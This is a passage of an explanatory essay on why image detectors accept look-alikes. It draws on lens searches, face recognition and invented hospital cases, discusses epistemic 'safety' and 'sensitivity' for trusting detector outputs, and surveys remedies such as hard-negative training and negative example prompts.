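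Precision predicted from test results has sometimes been nearly right. In *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks* (2018), the test rates implied that a million images would yield about 100 lenses and 10,000 false alarms, a precision of 1%. The researchers examined 7,301 of the images their networks picked out and found 52 lens candidates, or 0.7%.

*Euclid* (2024), a study of early images of the Perseus region from the European space telescope Euclid, reports that all its networks did extremely well on simulated data, but that the best precision on real images was about 11%. Human volunteers could usually identify the false alarms as spiral galaxies or other familiar objects, so the images generally contained the information needed to reject them, but the networks didn't use it.

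Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025), in *From simulations to sky*, then measured the gap with a single network. They had 497 lens candidates from an earlier search of 1,086,554 images, or about 2,200 non-lenses for every lens. If n is the acceptance rate for all non-lenses together, the precision formula becomes

precision = t / (t + 2,200 × n)

They trained the network on simulated lenses, made by adding artificial arcs to pictures of real galaxies. They tested it on more simulated lenses, and then on 110 real ones with 30,000 non-lenses from a random sample of the survey. Afterwards they retrained it with real lenses and non-lenses. The table gives precision at two sensitivity settings, which find 50% and 90% of the lenses in the test. The last row is the area under the curve (AUC), a popular score equal to the chance that the network rates a random lens above a random non-lens.

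| | Simulated lenses | Real lenses | Real lenses, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision when finding 50% | 100% | 24% | 84% |
| Precision when finding 90% | 100% | 3% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

The fall from 100% to 24% reflects spectrum bias that came more from a change in the targets than from harder look-alikes. The simulated test already contained plenty of hard look-alikes. Nearly half its non-lenses were spirals, and ring galaxies were also more common than in the survey. But many simulated lenses have bright, complete rings, while most real ones have fainter, broken arcs. To find half the real lenses, the astronomers had to accept lower scores, which let in more ordinary galaxies.

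The perfect score on simulations was also weaker evidence than it seems. The test used about 1,000 held-out non-lenses, 20% of a collection of 5,000. A network that accepts none of 1,000 could still have a true acceptance rate as high as 0.3%. With 2,200 non-lenses per lens and half the lenses found, that rate would give a precision of only 7%.

Even 30,000 non-lenses is a small sample at such a ratio. A precision of 24% corresponds to about 22 false alarms among the 30,000, and the retrained network's 84% to only one or two. One more false alarm would lower the 84% to about 75%. Lines and colleagues name the small number of lenses in the test as a main source of uncertainty, but there are even fewer false alarms.

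Retraining raised the AUC only from 0.941 to 0.969, while precision at the stricter setting more than tripled. The AUC shows little of this improvement because it counts every non-lens equally, including the great majority that no network would confuse with a lens. Astronomers look only at the highest-scoring images, so they need to know how many of those are non-lenses.

Lines and colleagues deliberately used random non-lenses in the real test and left out those that earlier networks had wrongly picked. A random sample contains each kind of galaxy in its true proportion, so the combined rate n is correct for the rest of the same survey, and they don't need a separate rate for spirals. They would need one to predict precision in a survey with a different mix of galaxies, because the combined rate would fail there, as Rule 1's combined rate from Hospital A fails at Hospital B.

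Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of sampling in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, for the next, much larger Euclid search. They set aside an area of sky to measure how precision changes with a network's ranking of the images. For each of five networks, they took all the top 2,000 images, half of the next 4,000 and a quarter of the next 8,000, so each image from the lowest band stood for four. They added about 30,000 random images. Volunteers looked at all the selected images, and experts graded the promising ones.

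The measurements gave them a curve for each network instead of a single score, and they used the curves to decide that volunteers would inspect images down to the rank at which precision fell to 8%. Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026) report in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* that, for two of the networks, experts judged none of the 1,000 highest-scoring images to be definite non-lenses. Those 1,000 include images the experts graded only as possible lenses. The grades are also opinions, and Holloway and colleagues say that researchers often disagree on them.

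To estimate how many lenses the networks had missed, the team also sent volunteers 50,000 random images from the full search. Experts graded eight candidates from these as sure or probable. Holloway and colleagues estimate that the search found 73% (abstract) or 78% (main text) of the sure lenses, though in either case the true figure could be about 15 points lower. Random images are the right sample for this estimate because they can include lenses that every network scored low, but lenses are so rare that even 50,000 images contain few.

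### Searching a million faces

A false alarm rate that seems negligible can also produce many false alarms if the program makes enough comparisons. At a passport gate, a face recognition program compares a traveller with one photograph, but in a search it compares a photograph with everyone in a database. Each person added is another possible look-alike.

If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

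1 − (1 − f)^N

The table uses one false match per million comparisons, and assumes that the person in the photograph is not in the database.

| People in the database | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

These sizes and rates are realistic. ROC (2025), a face recognition supplier, reports its results for border checks, which compare one face with another, at a setting of one false match per million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another supplier, says that NIST, the American standards institute, uses a database of 12 million identities in its largest search test.

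Current search programs do far better than the table's figures because their makers don't use a border-gate threshold for searches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the false positive rate of a whole search as depending on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes results in which a program from NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people not enrolled gave a false match. If comparisons were independent, reaching that false positive rate with a million people enrolled would take a false match rate of about one per billion comparisons. So a team that moves a program from gates to searches, or from a small database to a large one, has to set the threshold again and measure how many people the program then misses.

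Comparisons aren't fully independent, because some people resemble each other more than chance would suggest. On its page about iris recognition, NIST cites work that found a small correlation between the scores of twins, and a much stronger one for some newer programs. If false matches in a face search cluster in the same way, someone whose relatives are all in the database would get several and most people would get none. The average number per search would stay the same, but fewer than 63% of searches against a million people would produce a false match. The table's middle column is therefore more reliable than its last.

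Even one false match per 1,000 searches can be too many when few of the people searched for are in the database. Suppose a station checks every passer-by against a watchlist, one passer-by in 10,000 is on it, and NEC's rates still hold. Precision would then be 9%, so about one alarm in 11 would be correct. Pictures from station cameras are usually poorer than posed ones, so the real precision would probably be lower.

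## Judging whether a correct answer could easily have been wrong

Precision is an average over many alarms, but a doctor at Hospital B has one alarm about one patient. Suppose the patient does have Covid. Rule 1 was right, but it would probably have given the same answer about a patient with SARS, and nearly twice as many of its alarms at Hospital B come from SARS patients as from Covid patients. Philosophers call an answer safe if it could not easily have been wrong, a condition meant to exclude this kind of luck from knowledge.

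### Three versions of the safety condition

Suppose someone looks at a clock that has stopped at 8:14, and the time happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it, because clocks are usually right. But if she had looked a minute later, she would have been wrong, so most philosophers deny that she knows the time.

Philosophers often describe what could have happened in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close if it differs from the actual one only in small or easily changed respects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions of safety stated in these terms. Ernest Sosa's 1999 version requires that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. Timothy Williamson's requires that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.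 Neither allows a false belief in any close world.

Duncan Pritchard allows a few false beliefs in fairly close worlds but none in the closest, based on his analysis of luck. You are luckier if a sniper's bullet misses you by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, because a smaller change would have killed you.

A belief's safety depends only on worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. A detector that misses half its targets can still give safe alarms, because without an alarm, no one forms the false belief that a target is present.

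Vandenburgh argues that where SARS is fairly common, even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have been a SARS patient. This might mean that the same person could easily have caught SARS instead, which may not be true if, for example, she caught Covid from her husband and has been near nobody with SARS. It might also mean that somebody else, who does have SARS, could easily have been scanned instead.

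Vandenburgh needs the second meaning, and he gets it by treating the patient as a random draw from the local population. Sosa's version doesn't cover this, because it concerns a single claim about a single patient. It has the same problem when Henry, the driver among the fake barns, thinks "that is a barn", since that particular building could never have been a facade. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Williamson and Pritchard can handle such cases because they also count false beliefs about other things, if the person would form them in the same way.

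### How safety differs from sensitivity

In 1981 Robert Nozick had proposed a similar condition, which philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. It is safe when it would be true if the person held it. These conditions differ, though they sound equivalent. Suppose Olga wants to see Boris at a party, and Boris wants to avoid her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had, because he would have been glad to go without her.

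Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, explains that Nozick had to hold the method of forming the belief fixed. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would still believe it. But she knows he is well, because seeing him is a different method from hearing it from her family.

For a detector, each condition has a rough counterpart among the figures from the two invented hospitals.

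| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the patient does not have Covid (compare sensitivity) | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Chance that the patient does not have Covid if there is an alarm (compare safety) | 18% | 67% |

If a Covid patient at Hospital B had not had Covid, they would most likely have had neither disease, like 8,500 of the 9,500 other patients, and Rule 1 would probably have raised no alarm. A correct alarm there can therefore be sensitive in Nozick's sense but unsafe. His term is also confusing in a hospital, where "sensitivity" means the hit rate. The hit rate is closer to another of his conditions, that the person would believe the claim if it were true.

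Sensitivity also has an odd consequence for altered images. Suppose a doctor gets a correct Covid alarm and believes that nobody has replaced a healthy patient's scan with a copy of a Covid scan. She would still believe this if somebody had, so the belief isn't sensitive. On Nozick's view, as on Dretske's view of the painted mules, she could know that the patient has Covid without knowing that the patient isn't a healthy person with a swapped scan. On the safety view, she can know both if such swaps are far-fetched at her hospital.

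### Why trusting a detector might require safety

Vandenburgh defines trusting a program as treating its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry. He argues we should do this only when we are in a position to know the output is correct. Since knowledge requires safety, we shouldn't trust a detector whose correct answers could easily have been wrong.

Vandenburgh uses a well-known legal example to argue that knowledge matters, not just a high chance of being right. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should look for witnesses before making it pay. He says we should likewise keep inquiring when a detector gives us a probable answer but not knowledge.

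The principle that we should act only on what we know is open to doubt. Doctors isolate patients who may well not be infectious, and the astronomers searching Euclid's images had volunteers inspect them down to a precision of 8%. Both groups use an uncertain answer as a reason to take precautions or look more closely, which isn't trust in Vandenburgh's sense. His argument therefore applies to a hospital that treats Rule 1's alarm as the diagnosis, but not to one that uses it to decide who gets a laboratory test.

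Safety is also less demanding than some other standards. One might think that a detector should never use an irrelevant feature, but Vandenburgh gives a small program that does so and still always answers correctly. Its job is to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is more than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant y changes the calculation but never the answer, so every answer is safe. So a saliency map that marks the border of an x-ray is still only a reason to investigate the detector.

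A detector's answers can be safe even if it can't withstand every possible attack. We learn things from what others tell us even though we can't always tell a convincing lie from the truth, because most people aren't trying to deceive us. A hospital can therefore protect the safety of its diagnoses by keeping attackers away from its scans, even if the detector could still be fooled. Vandenburgh thinks a detector may need to withstand every possible attack where nobody can secure the inputs and skilled attackers are likely, as with programs that look for automated accounts on social media.

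### Similar images and close worlds

Vandenburgh shows that the distance between two images, measured for example by averaging the differences between their pixels, is not a reliable guide to which possibilities are close. An answer can therefore be unsafe even if the detector gives correct answers to all sufficiently similar images, and it can be safe even if the detector gets some of them wrong.

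The distance between two x-rays doesn't measure how much the world would have to change to produce one instead of the other. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, very little about the world would have been different, but the whole x-ray would have shifted, so the pixels might differ greatly. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the distance between the copy and the original would be zero, but a lot would have to change for an ordinary Covid case to become a case of hacking.

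Hospitals A and B provide another reason. The distance between a given Covid scan and a given SARS scan is the same at both hospitals, but the possibility that a Covid-like scan comes from a SARS patient is much closer at Hospital B. No measure that depends only on the two images can capture this difference.

A team that tests a detector against every small change to the pixels of its test images learns something about how well the detector resists tampering, but not whether its alarms could easily have been wrong. To judge that, the team also needs to know what else could easily have been in front of the scanner.

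### Treating a probable error as a close one

Vandenburgh suggests that an error is close if its probability, given the detector's output, is above some threshold. At Hospital B, 900 of Rule 1's 1,460 alarms are for SARS patients, so an alarm has a 62% chance of being for a SARS patient. At Hospital A the chance is 1.6%. With any threshold between these figures, the SARS error is close at Hospital B but not at Hospital A.

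He doesn't specify a threshold, and the choice makes a large difference. The next table shows how many of 10,000 patients must have SARS for the error to count as close, if 500 have Covid. The middle column counts only SARS errors, and the last column every false alarm.

| Threshold | SARS patients needed, counting SARS errors | SARS patients needed, counting all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | None |
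| 5% | 34 | None |
| 20% | 158 | 27 |
| 50% | 627 | 427 |

"None" means that Rule 1's alarms are already unsafe without any SARS patients, because patients with neither disease cause about 17% of them.

If we count all errors together, the chance that an alarm is wrong is 1 minus the precision. Calling an alarm safe then means that it is correct and that precision in this place is high enough. With a threshold of 20%, the limit of 27 SARS patients is the number at which precision is exactly 80%, and a buyer can calculate it without the philosophical concept of safety.

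### What safety adds to a measured precision

Reliabilists should welcome this result. They hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Some philosophers apply this view to computer programs and call it computational reliabilism. Vandenburgh notes that besides test scores, its supporters look for a record of successful use, evidence of robustness and the support of experts in the subject, and they agree that what matters is reliability where people use the program. A reliabilist can therefore reject Rule 1 at Hospital B because of its precision there, and may wonder what safety adds.

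One reply is that safety concerns a single answer, while reliability is an average over many. Rule 1 is 89.9% accurate overall at Hospital B, but some of its answers deserve much more confidence than others. The table below divides them further by whether the scan shows the extra sign that Rule 2 requires, which Rule 1 ignores but a radiologist could look for.

| Rule 1's answer at Hospital B | Patients | Share of answers that are wrong |
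|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and the scan shows the sign | 625 | 28% |
| Alarm, and the scan does not show the sign | 835 | 97% |
| No alarm | 8,540 | 0.3% |

A doctor who sees only the alarm has the same evidence about each of the 1,460 flagged patients. Looking for the sign as well gives her better evidence about each one.

But a reliabilist can use this table too, by treating "alarm with the sign" as a separate process. It is hard to say how narrowly to define a process, just as it was hard to say how small a group of patients to count. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that safety has the same problem, because it also depends on what counts as forming a belief in the same way, and that Williamson acknowledges this.

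The other answer is that safety covers errors that could easily happen but haven't happened yet. Suppose Hospital A agrees on Monday to take patients from a nearby SARS clinic whenever the clinic is full. By Friday none has come, so the week's record contains no alarms for clinic patients. But one of them could easily have been in the scanner, so the week's alarms may be less safe than they appear from the record.

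This is a good objection to anyone who measures reliability only by counting past results, but it is weaker against a reliabilist who considers what the process would tend to do under the new agreement. The same choice arises for Vandenburgh's threshold, because a probability calculated from the week's patients would also miss the clinic. Safety is useful here mainly as a reminder to ask what could have arrived, but a careful reliabilist would ask that too.

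### Safety without probabilities

In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) thinks that safety depends on what happens in close worlds, however probable those worlds are, and he rejects the idea that it is a matter of low probability. His reasons, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, come from the way we ordinarily talk about danger.

If "safe" means that the probability of error is below some threshold, the definition must also require that the answer be correct. Someone who was shot was not safe from being shot, even if their risk was low. Similarly, if a detector's precision is 99.9%, each alarm has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, including the one in a thousand that is wrong. Without the added requirement, that false alarm would count as safe.

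Williamson also considers someone who is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anybody else, and who is therefore safe from being shot. But if the risk from each of them is merely small, the total risk may be large. Rule 1 has this problem at Hospital A, where 95 of its 579 alarms (16%) come from patients with neither Covid nor SARS. Suppose these patients have ten different conditions in equal numbers. Each condition then accounts for only 1.6% of the alarms, so with a 5% threshold none of the errors counts as close, and every correct alarm seems safe. If we count the ten conditions as one kind of error, no alarm is safe. A tester who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to all false alarms together.

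Williamson's view has its own difficulty with large numbers. Suppose 100 alarms are correct, and a doctor safely believes of each patient that they have Covid. If she concludes from these beliefs that all 100 patients have it, his view counts that conclusion as safe too. But if each alarm had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all 100 being right was only 37%. Williamson accepts that people can know things that were objectively improbable. A hospital deciding how many beds to set aside should still plan for about one mistake.

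Lotteries are another reason to separate safety from probability. Pritchard argues that you can't know from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, but you can know it by reading the result in a newspaper, even if misprints are more common than wins. Only a few balls would have to fall differently for your ticket to win, while a misprint would have to get past several checks. Critics reply that a misprint might need only one small technical fault. By Pritchard's reasoning, Hospital A's ten SARS patients may be enough to make every alarm unsafe, because changing only the order of the queue could put one of them in the scanner.

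A tester who gives up probability needs another way to decide which worlds are close, and Williamson does not offer one. He thinks we can't decide whether two cases are similar enough without already having a view about whether the person knows. Bogardus's *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) also notes that Williamson doesn't intend his talk of similar cases as an independent test. Nobody can therefore use the theory to check a detector, though this is no fault in a theory of how knowledge works.

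Probability is also hard to apply. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions 6* reports an objection by the philosopher John Hawthorne to defining closeness by objective chance. The chance of a past event is already fixed, so beliefs about the past would be trivially safe, while beliefs about the future would be too risky. For example, a Covid patient already has Covid by the time of the scan, so the chance that the patient has SARS instead is zero. Vandenburgh avoids this problem by using the share of similar alarms that are wrong rather than the chance that this patient has a different disease. But that share depends on which population the tester counts, so the tester still has to decide where to draw the boundary, as with the choice of look-alikes.

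### Vandenburgh's causal version

Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, offers a version that keeps probabilities but adds a requirement about what caused the evidence. His main example is someone who sees what looks like a sheep. For a Covid detector, the same scheme is

A = (C and not U′) or U

A means that the alarm went off, and C that the patient has Covid. U′ means that something stopped Covid from causing an alarm, and U that something other than Covid caused one. The alarm is causally safe if U is improbable given A and did not happen in this case. The second requirement deals with Williamson's point about the person who was shot, because it excludes every false alarm.

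Vandenburgh's account also excludes some correct alarms that other versions of safety would accept. Suppose a hospital installs a detector in a ward where every patient has laboratory-confirmed Covid, and the detector responds only to the letter marking the left side of the x-ray. Its precision is 100%, and none of its alarms could easily have been false, because everyone in the ward has Covid. But the alarms give a doctor no information about the lungs, and on Vandenburgh's account they are unsafe because the letter caused them. Philosophers have a similar example of a broken thermometer that is always right because a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match its reading.

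Causal safety is less affected by near misses. In a case based on one by Juan Comesaña, Judy tells John that a party will be at Andy's house. Andy wants to avoid John and has asked Judy to warn him if she invites John, so that he can move the party. John happens to introduce himself as Jack, so Judy doesn't warn Andy and the party stays at his house. John seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh says that John's belief is causally safe, because the party didn't move and hosts seldom move parties after announcing the place. Similarly, if an ambulance carrying a SARS patient almost came to Hospital A but went elsewhere, that one near miss would not make the day's correct alarms causally unsafe.

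Vandenburgh leaves the threshold open here too, but in one example he says that a witness who is right about 80% of the time can give us knowledge that a Blue Bus caused the crash, although the company's 80% share of the buses can't. If so, the threshold must be at least 20%. Rule 1's correct alarms at Hospital A would then pass, since 18% of its alarms there are wrong, and those at Hospital B would fail.

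However, he applies the threshold to each source of error separately. Suppose 50 people say they will come to your party, and each has a 10% chance of not turning up. If we can ignore a 10% chance, your belief that all 50 will come can be causally safe, even though the chance that they all come is about 1 in 200 if they decide independently. Similarly, each of the ten rare conditions at Hospital A can fall below the threshold, even if their combined risk does not. Causal safety therefore improves on precision by taking into account what caused the alarm, but it can't replace precision as a measure of total risk.

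### Whether knowledge requires safety

Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe. Baumann imagines two bank robbers in a small town, Gottit and Nogood. Nogood always robs banks in a perfect Gottit mask, and Gottit in a perfect Nogood mask. One day Frank sees what looks like Nogood leaving the bank. Then the mask slips, for the only time ever, and Frank sees that it's Gottit. Baumann says Frank clearly knows who the robber is. But Frank could easily have believed that Gottit had robbed the bank when it was Nogood in his usual mask, so his belief is not safe.

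A defender of safety could reply that seeing a mask slip is a different method from just seeing a face. Baumann sees no good reason why this difference should make the other worlds more distant. He compares Frank with a witness in a second story, where many robbers wear Gottit masks and the real Gottit has forgotten his own disguise. That witness sees Gottit's bare face but does not know that it is Gottit. Baumann thinks the two witnesses' reasons are too similar for one belief to be safe and the other unsafe.

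Vandenburgh's threshold can separate the two stories. In the second, most people who look like Gottit are someone else. In the first, Frank sees a Nogood mask slip and Gottit's face beneath it. This could mislead him only if a robber wore two masks, and Baumann stipulates that nobody in the town does. The slip greatly changes the probability of error, as the extra sign on a scan does at Hospital B. This reply works only if we count the slip as part of Frank's evidence, but he did notice it.

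Baumann also doubts that there is any non-arbitrary ranking of worlds by closeness, and this more general objection is harder to answer. We can be sure that Frank knows while being quite unsure which worlds are close, which would be surprising if knowledge depended on closeness. A tester who replaces this vague judgement with a probability threshold still has to choose the population, the evidence and the threshold itself, but can publish and defend these definite choices.

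Other critics think that a person knows something if they are right because of their own ability, and that nearby facades need not prevent this. Littlejohn (2014) defends this view in *Fake Barns and False Dilemmas*, arguing that the usual objection from fake barns rests on mistakes about what an ability is. Sosa has also moved toward this view and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, now allows for some lucky knowledge. If these critics are right, Henry knows that he sees a barn. It is less clear that Rule 1 has the relevant ability, because it can tell Covid from healthy lungs but not from SARS.

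The general public seems closer to the critics. *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* reports a survey of 234 people recruited in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York, and analyses the answers of the 169 who passed two comprehension questions. They read about Gerald, who is driving through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and residents have put up false house fronts. He correctly points out a cow and a real house. Some participants rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

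| Average rating | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has not yet passed any false houses | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has already passed many | 5.19 | 4.51 |

The false fronts lowered the ratings, but people still tended to say that Gerald knew he had seen a house. The number of false fronts he had already passed made no detectable difference, but the participants' age did. Those aged 30 or under rated his knowledge of the house at 4.89 on average, while older participants rated it at 3.64, which was not clearly above the midpoint of 3. The researchers warn that it's uncertain how to interpret the midpoint. They also mention a study using a version in which all the other barns were fake, where only a minority said the person knew when the case followed a clear example of knowledge or of its absence.

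*Knowledge and Luck* (Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, 2015) reports a similar pattern. Participants often declined to say that someone knew something when luck changed why the belief was true, but a threat that came to nothing affected their answers much less. Vandenburgh allows that such survey results support calculating the probability of error over a wide area, where facades are rare, although he prefers the local area. The surveys are evidence about how people use the word "know", but they don't show whether Gerald should buy one of the houses without looking behind it.

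The dispute also arises in practice, with faked videos. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) argues that realistic fakes put viewers in much the same position as Henry. He concludes that Pritchard's account then leads to scepticism about what we can learn from online videos, and considers ability-based views that might avoid this. Vandenburgh similarly accepts that if fakes become common enough on a site, we can't know that any photograph there is genuine without further evidence. Whether this scepticism is a fault in the theory or is correct about the site depends partly on what other evidence viewers have. Someone who can trace a clip to the person who filmed it has better reason to believe it than someone who knows only that it appeared on the site.

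### Decisions that do not depend on who is right

Hospital B shouldn't put patients in a Covid ward based on Rule 1's alarm alone. A reliabilist will object to doing so because two-thirds of the alarms are wrong, and a supporter of the safety condition on knowledge will object because even the correct ones could easily have been wrong. Someone who thinks that knowledge depends on ability might say that a doctor knows the diagnosis in the 475 correct cases. But the doctor can't tell from the alarm alone which cases those are, so this knowledge doesn't help her decide where to send a patient.

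Reliabilists and supporters of safety also have reason to judge alarms and non-alarms separately. At Hospital B, only 0.3% of the patients for whom Rule 1 raises no alarm have Covid, so a doctor can rely on its non-alarms without relying on its alarms.

In the ward where everyone has Covid, the detector that reads the side letter has perfect precision, but this is not evidence that it will work elsewhere. To find that out, the hospital has to test it on people without Covid. The hospital needs this test whether or not the detector's alarms in the ward count as knowledge.

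The theories disagree about near misses, such as the ambulance that almost brought a SARS patient to Hospital A. A supporter of the safety theory might say that the day's correct alarms were unsafe, while Vandenburgh would say that they were causally safe. For its next decision, the hospital only needs to find out why the ambulance nearly came. If the service has changed its routes, staff should recalculate the precision before the next SARS patient arrives, but if the driver took a wrong turn, they can keep using the old figure.

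## Reducing the number of look-alikes accepted

A team whose detector accepts too many look-alikes can retrain it, show it examples of what to reject, have it decline unfamiliar inputs, add another test, or limit where people use it. The choice depends mostly on whether the detector's input contains the difference between a target and a look-alike. If it doesn't, no change to the program can separate them.

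### Training on the detector's own false alarms

The usual remedy is hard-negative training. Engineers collect the detector's most confident false alarms from images without targets and check them, much as Lau and colleagues did to build a test. They then add the false alarms to the training set as non-targets and retrain the detector. The new version makes different mistakes, so they repeat the process until it stops helping.

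*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) describes two rounds of adding false alarms to the training set of a detector for bio-digesters, plants that make gas from organic waste. Each round added 100 false alarms, and average precision for whole sites rose from 0.52 to 0.76. But the reviews also found real sites missing from the records, 149 in one round, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra targets.

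If nobody had checked the alarms, the engineers would have trained the detector to reject those real sites. Text search has the same problem. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), unlabelled correct answers can end up among the hard negatives and severely degrade a search program. One remedy is to have a slower, more accurate program check the hard negatives before training.

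Look-alikes also have to be far more common in training than they are in most places. Training favours Rule 2, which rejects most SARS images, only once these images make up more than 0.31% of the training set. The team can pass that point by collecting more SARS scans or by using the existing ones more often. *Sequential Hard Mining* (2025) describes a way to reuse examples when training a detector of dividing cells. After each round of training, the examples that the best network got wrong become more likely to appear in the next round, and the others less likely. However, reusing scans adds no new patients to the training set.

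A network trained on so many SARS images will overestimate the probability of SARS in a place where the disease is rare. To correct this, the team multiplies the network's probability for each group by

(the group's share in the new place) / (the group's share in training)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the training mix was Hospital B's, with 5% Covid, 10% SARS and 85% neither, and the network gives a scan a 40% chance of Covid, 55% of SARS and 5% of neither. For Hospital A, the SARS figure shrinks a hundredfold, because SARS patients are 0.1% of the total there instead of 10%. The corrected chance of Covid is 87%. The network still uses what it learned about the difference between the diseases, but that evidence now has to outweigh the rarity of SARS.

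The correction works only if the network has a separate output for SARS. If its only outputs are "Covid" and "not Covid", no single correction factor is right for both SARS patients and healthy patients. The scans within each group also have to look the same in both places.

If a Covid scan and a SARS scan are interchangeable, a well-trained network gives both a one-in-three chance of being Covid rather than SARS at Hospital B. The correction changes this to 98% for Hospital A, which matches the 500 out of 510 patients there who have Covid. Hard-negative training can't separate interchangeable images, but the corrected network gives the best available answer at each hospital.

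### What fewer false alarms cost

Replacing Rule 1 with Rule 2 raises precision at Hospital B from 33% to 72%. In 10,000 scans, the hospital misses 25 more Covid patients but avoids 810 false alarms for SARS patients, or about 32 false alarms for each extra patient missed. Hospital A also misses 25 more patients but avoids only about 8 false alarms, so Rule 2 is worth using there only if the hospital considers a false alarm at least three times as bad as a missed patient. Even Hospital B should keep Rule 1 if it thinks missing one patient is worse than 32 false alarms. It would then need another way to deal with the false alarms.

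Retraining doesn't always lose so many targets. *Breakout-picker* (2026) describes a program that finds places where the wall of a borehole has broken away. Adding fractures and tool marks as hard negatives mainly reduced false alarms and made little difference to how the program outlined real breakouts.

Results for SAM 3 suggest that retraining is often better than changing a threshold. SAM 3 is a program that outlines everything in an image that matches a phrase. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that the program improved as its developers trained it on more hard negatives, which here were phrases for absent things that an earlier version had "found". The program also checks separately whether the thing is present, and *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) measured the effect of this check on seven tasks.

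| | Gives an answer when the thing is present | Declines when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| With the check switched off | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| After light fine-tuning | 98.2% | 89.2% |

Switching the check off reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, produced a program that made few errors of either kind.

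Hard-negative training can also fail to carry over from the collected look-alikes to new ones. *PERSIST* (2026) tested this with programs that detect cuts between shots in a video. Camera flashes and captions can look like cuts, so the researchers generated artificial ones and used them as hard negatives. They compared programs at settings that found the same share of real cuts. After retraining, false alarms fell from 887 to 603 (32%) on artificial test clips, but only from 2,665 to 2,447 (8%) on real footage. False alarms for captions rose from 181 to 196, even though the training set contained 4,024 caption examples.

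The researchers also built a program that checks whether the picture stays changed, as it does after a cut but not after a flash. It reduced false alarms on real footage to 2,147 without using hard negatives. If engineers know how look-alikes differ from targets, building that knowledge into the program may work better than adding more examples.

### Showing the detector what to reject

A school that has just started a band may not be able to wait for its supplier to retrain the gun detector. *T-Rex-Omni* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that users can give examples of look-alikes when they run it. It builds on T-Rex2, which finds objects similar to one the user has marked with a box, by letting the user also mark things to avoid. Someone searching for muffins, for example, can mark a chihuahua as something to avoid, because its face looks like a muffin.

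The detector converts each marked example into a list of numbers and calculates how similar each object in the image is to it. The object's score is then

σ(S_P − 0.3 × S_N)

where S_P is its similarity to the target example, S_N is its similarity to the closest negative example, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a chihuahua has a similarity of 1 to the muffin and 4 to the marked chihuahua. Its score falls from 0.73 to 0.45, so with a threshold of 0.5 it no longer causes an alarm. A real muffin with similarities of 3 and 1 falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. (These similarities are invented.) The factor of 0.3 worked best in the researchers' tests, and results got worse at 0.5 and above.

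On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, T-Rex2 had a mean average precision of 38.8. Subtracting the negative similarity raised it to 41.8 without retraining, and further training raised it to 43.6. The retrained detector still scored 42.0 without negative examples, so 3.2 of the 4.8 points gained came from the training and 1.6 from providing negative examples when the detector was used.

These gains are weak evidence about look-alikes, because the negative examples in the COCO test were badly fitting boxes around real targets, which Zhou and colleagues made by shifting or resizing the original boxes. For real look-alikes, they show only sample pictures and don't report an acceptance rate. In one picture, marking chihuahuas as negative examples removed every false alarm and kept all the muffins.

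The method also has drawbacks. Using three negative examples instead of one slowed the smaller version of the detector from 10.5 to 8.6 images a second. On a test of counting many small objects, its average error was 13.8, compared with 10.9 for T-Rex2.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that T-Rex-Omni adjusts an existing decision boundary and doesn't give the detector a better representation of rare objects. If a gun detector represents clarinets and rifles by nearly the same numbers, marking a clarinet will lower the scores of both. So after adding the clarinet, the school should measure both the acceptance rate for clarinets and, again, the hit rate for guns.

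### Declining to answer about unfamiliar inputs

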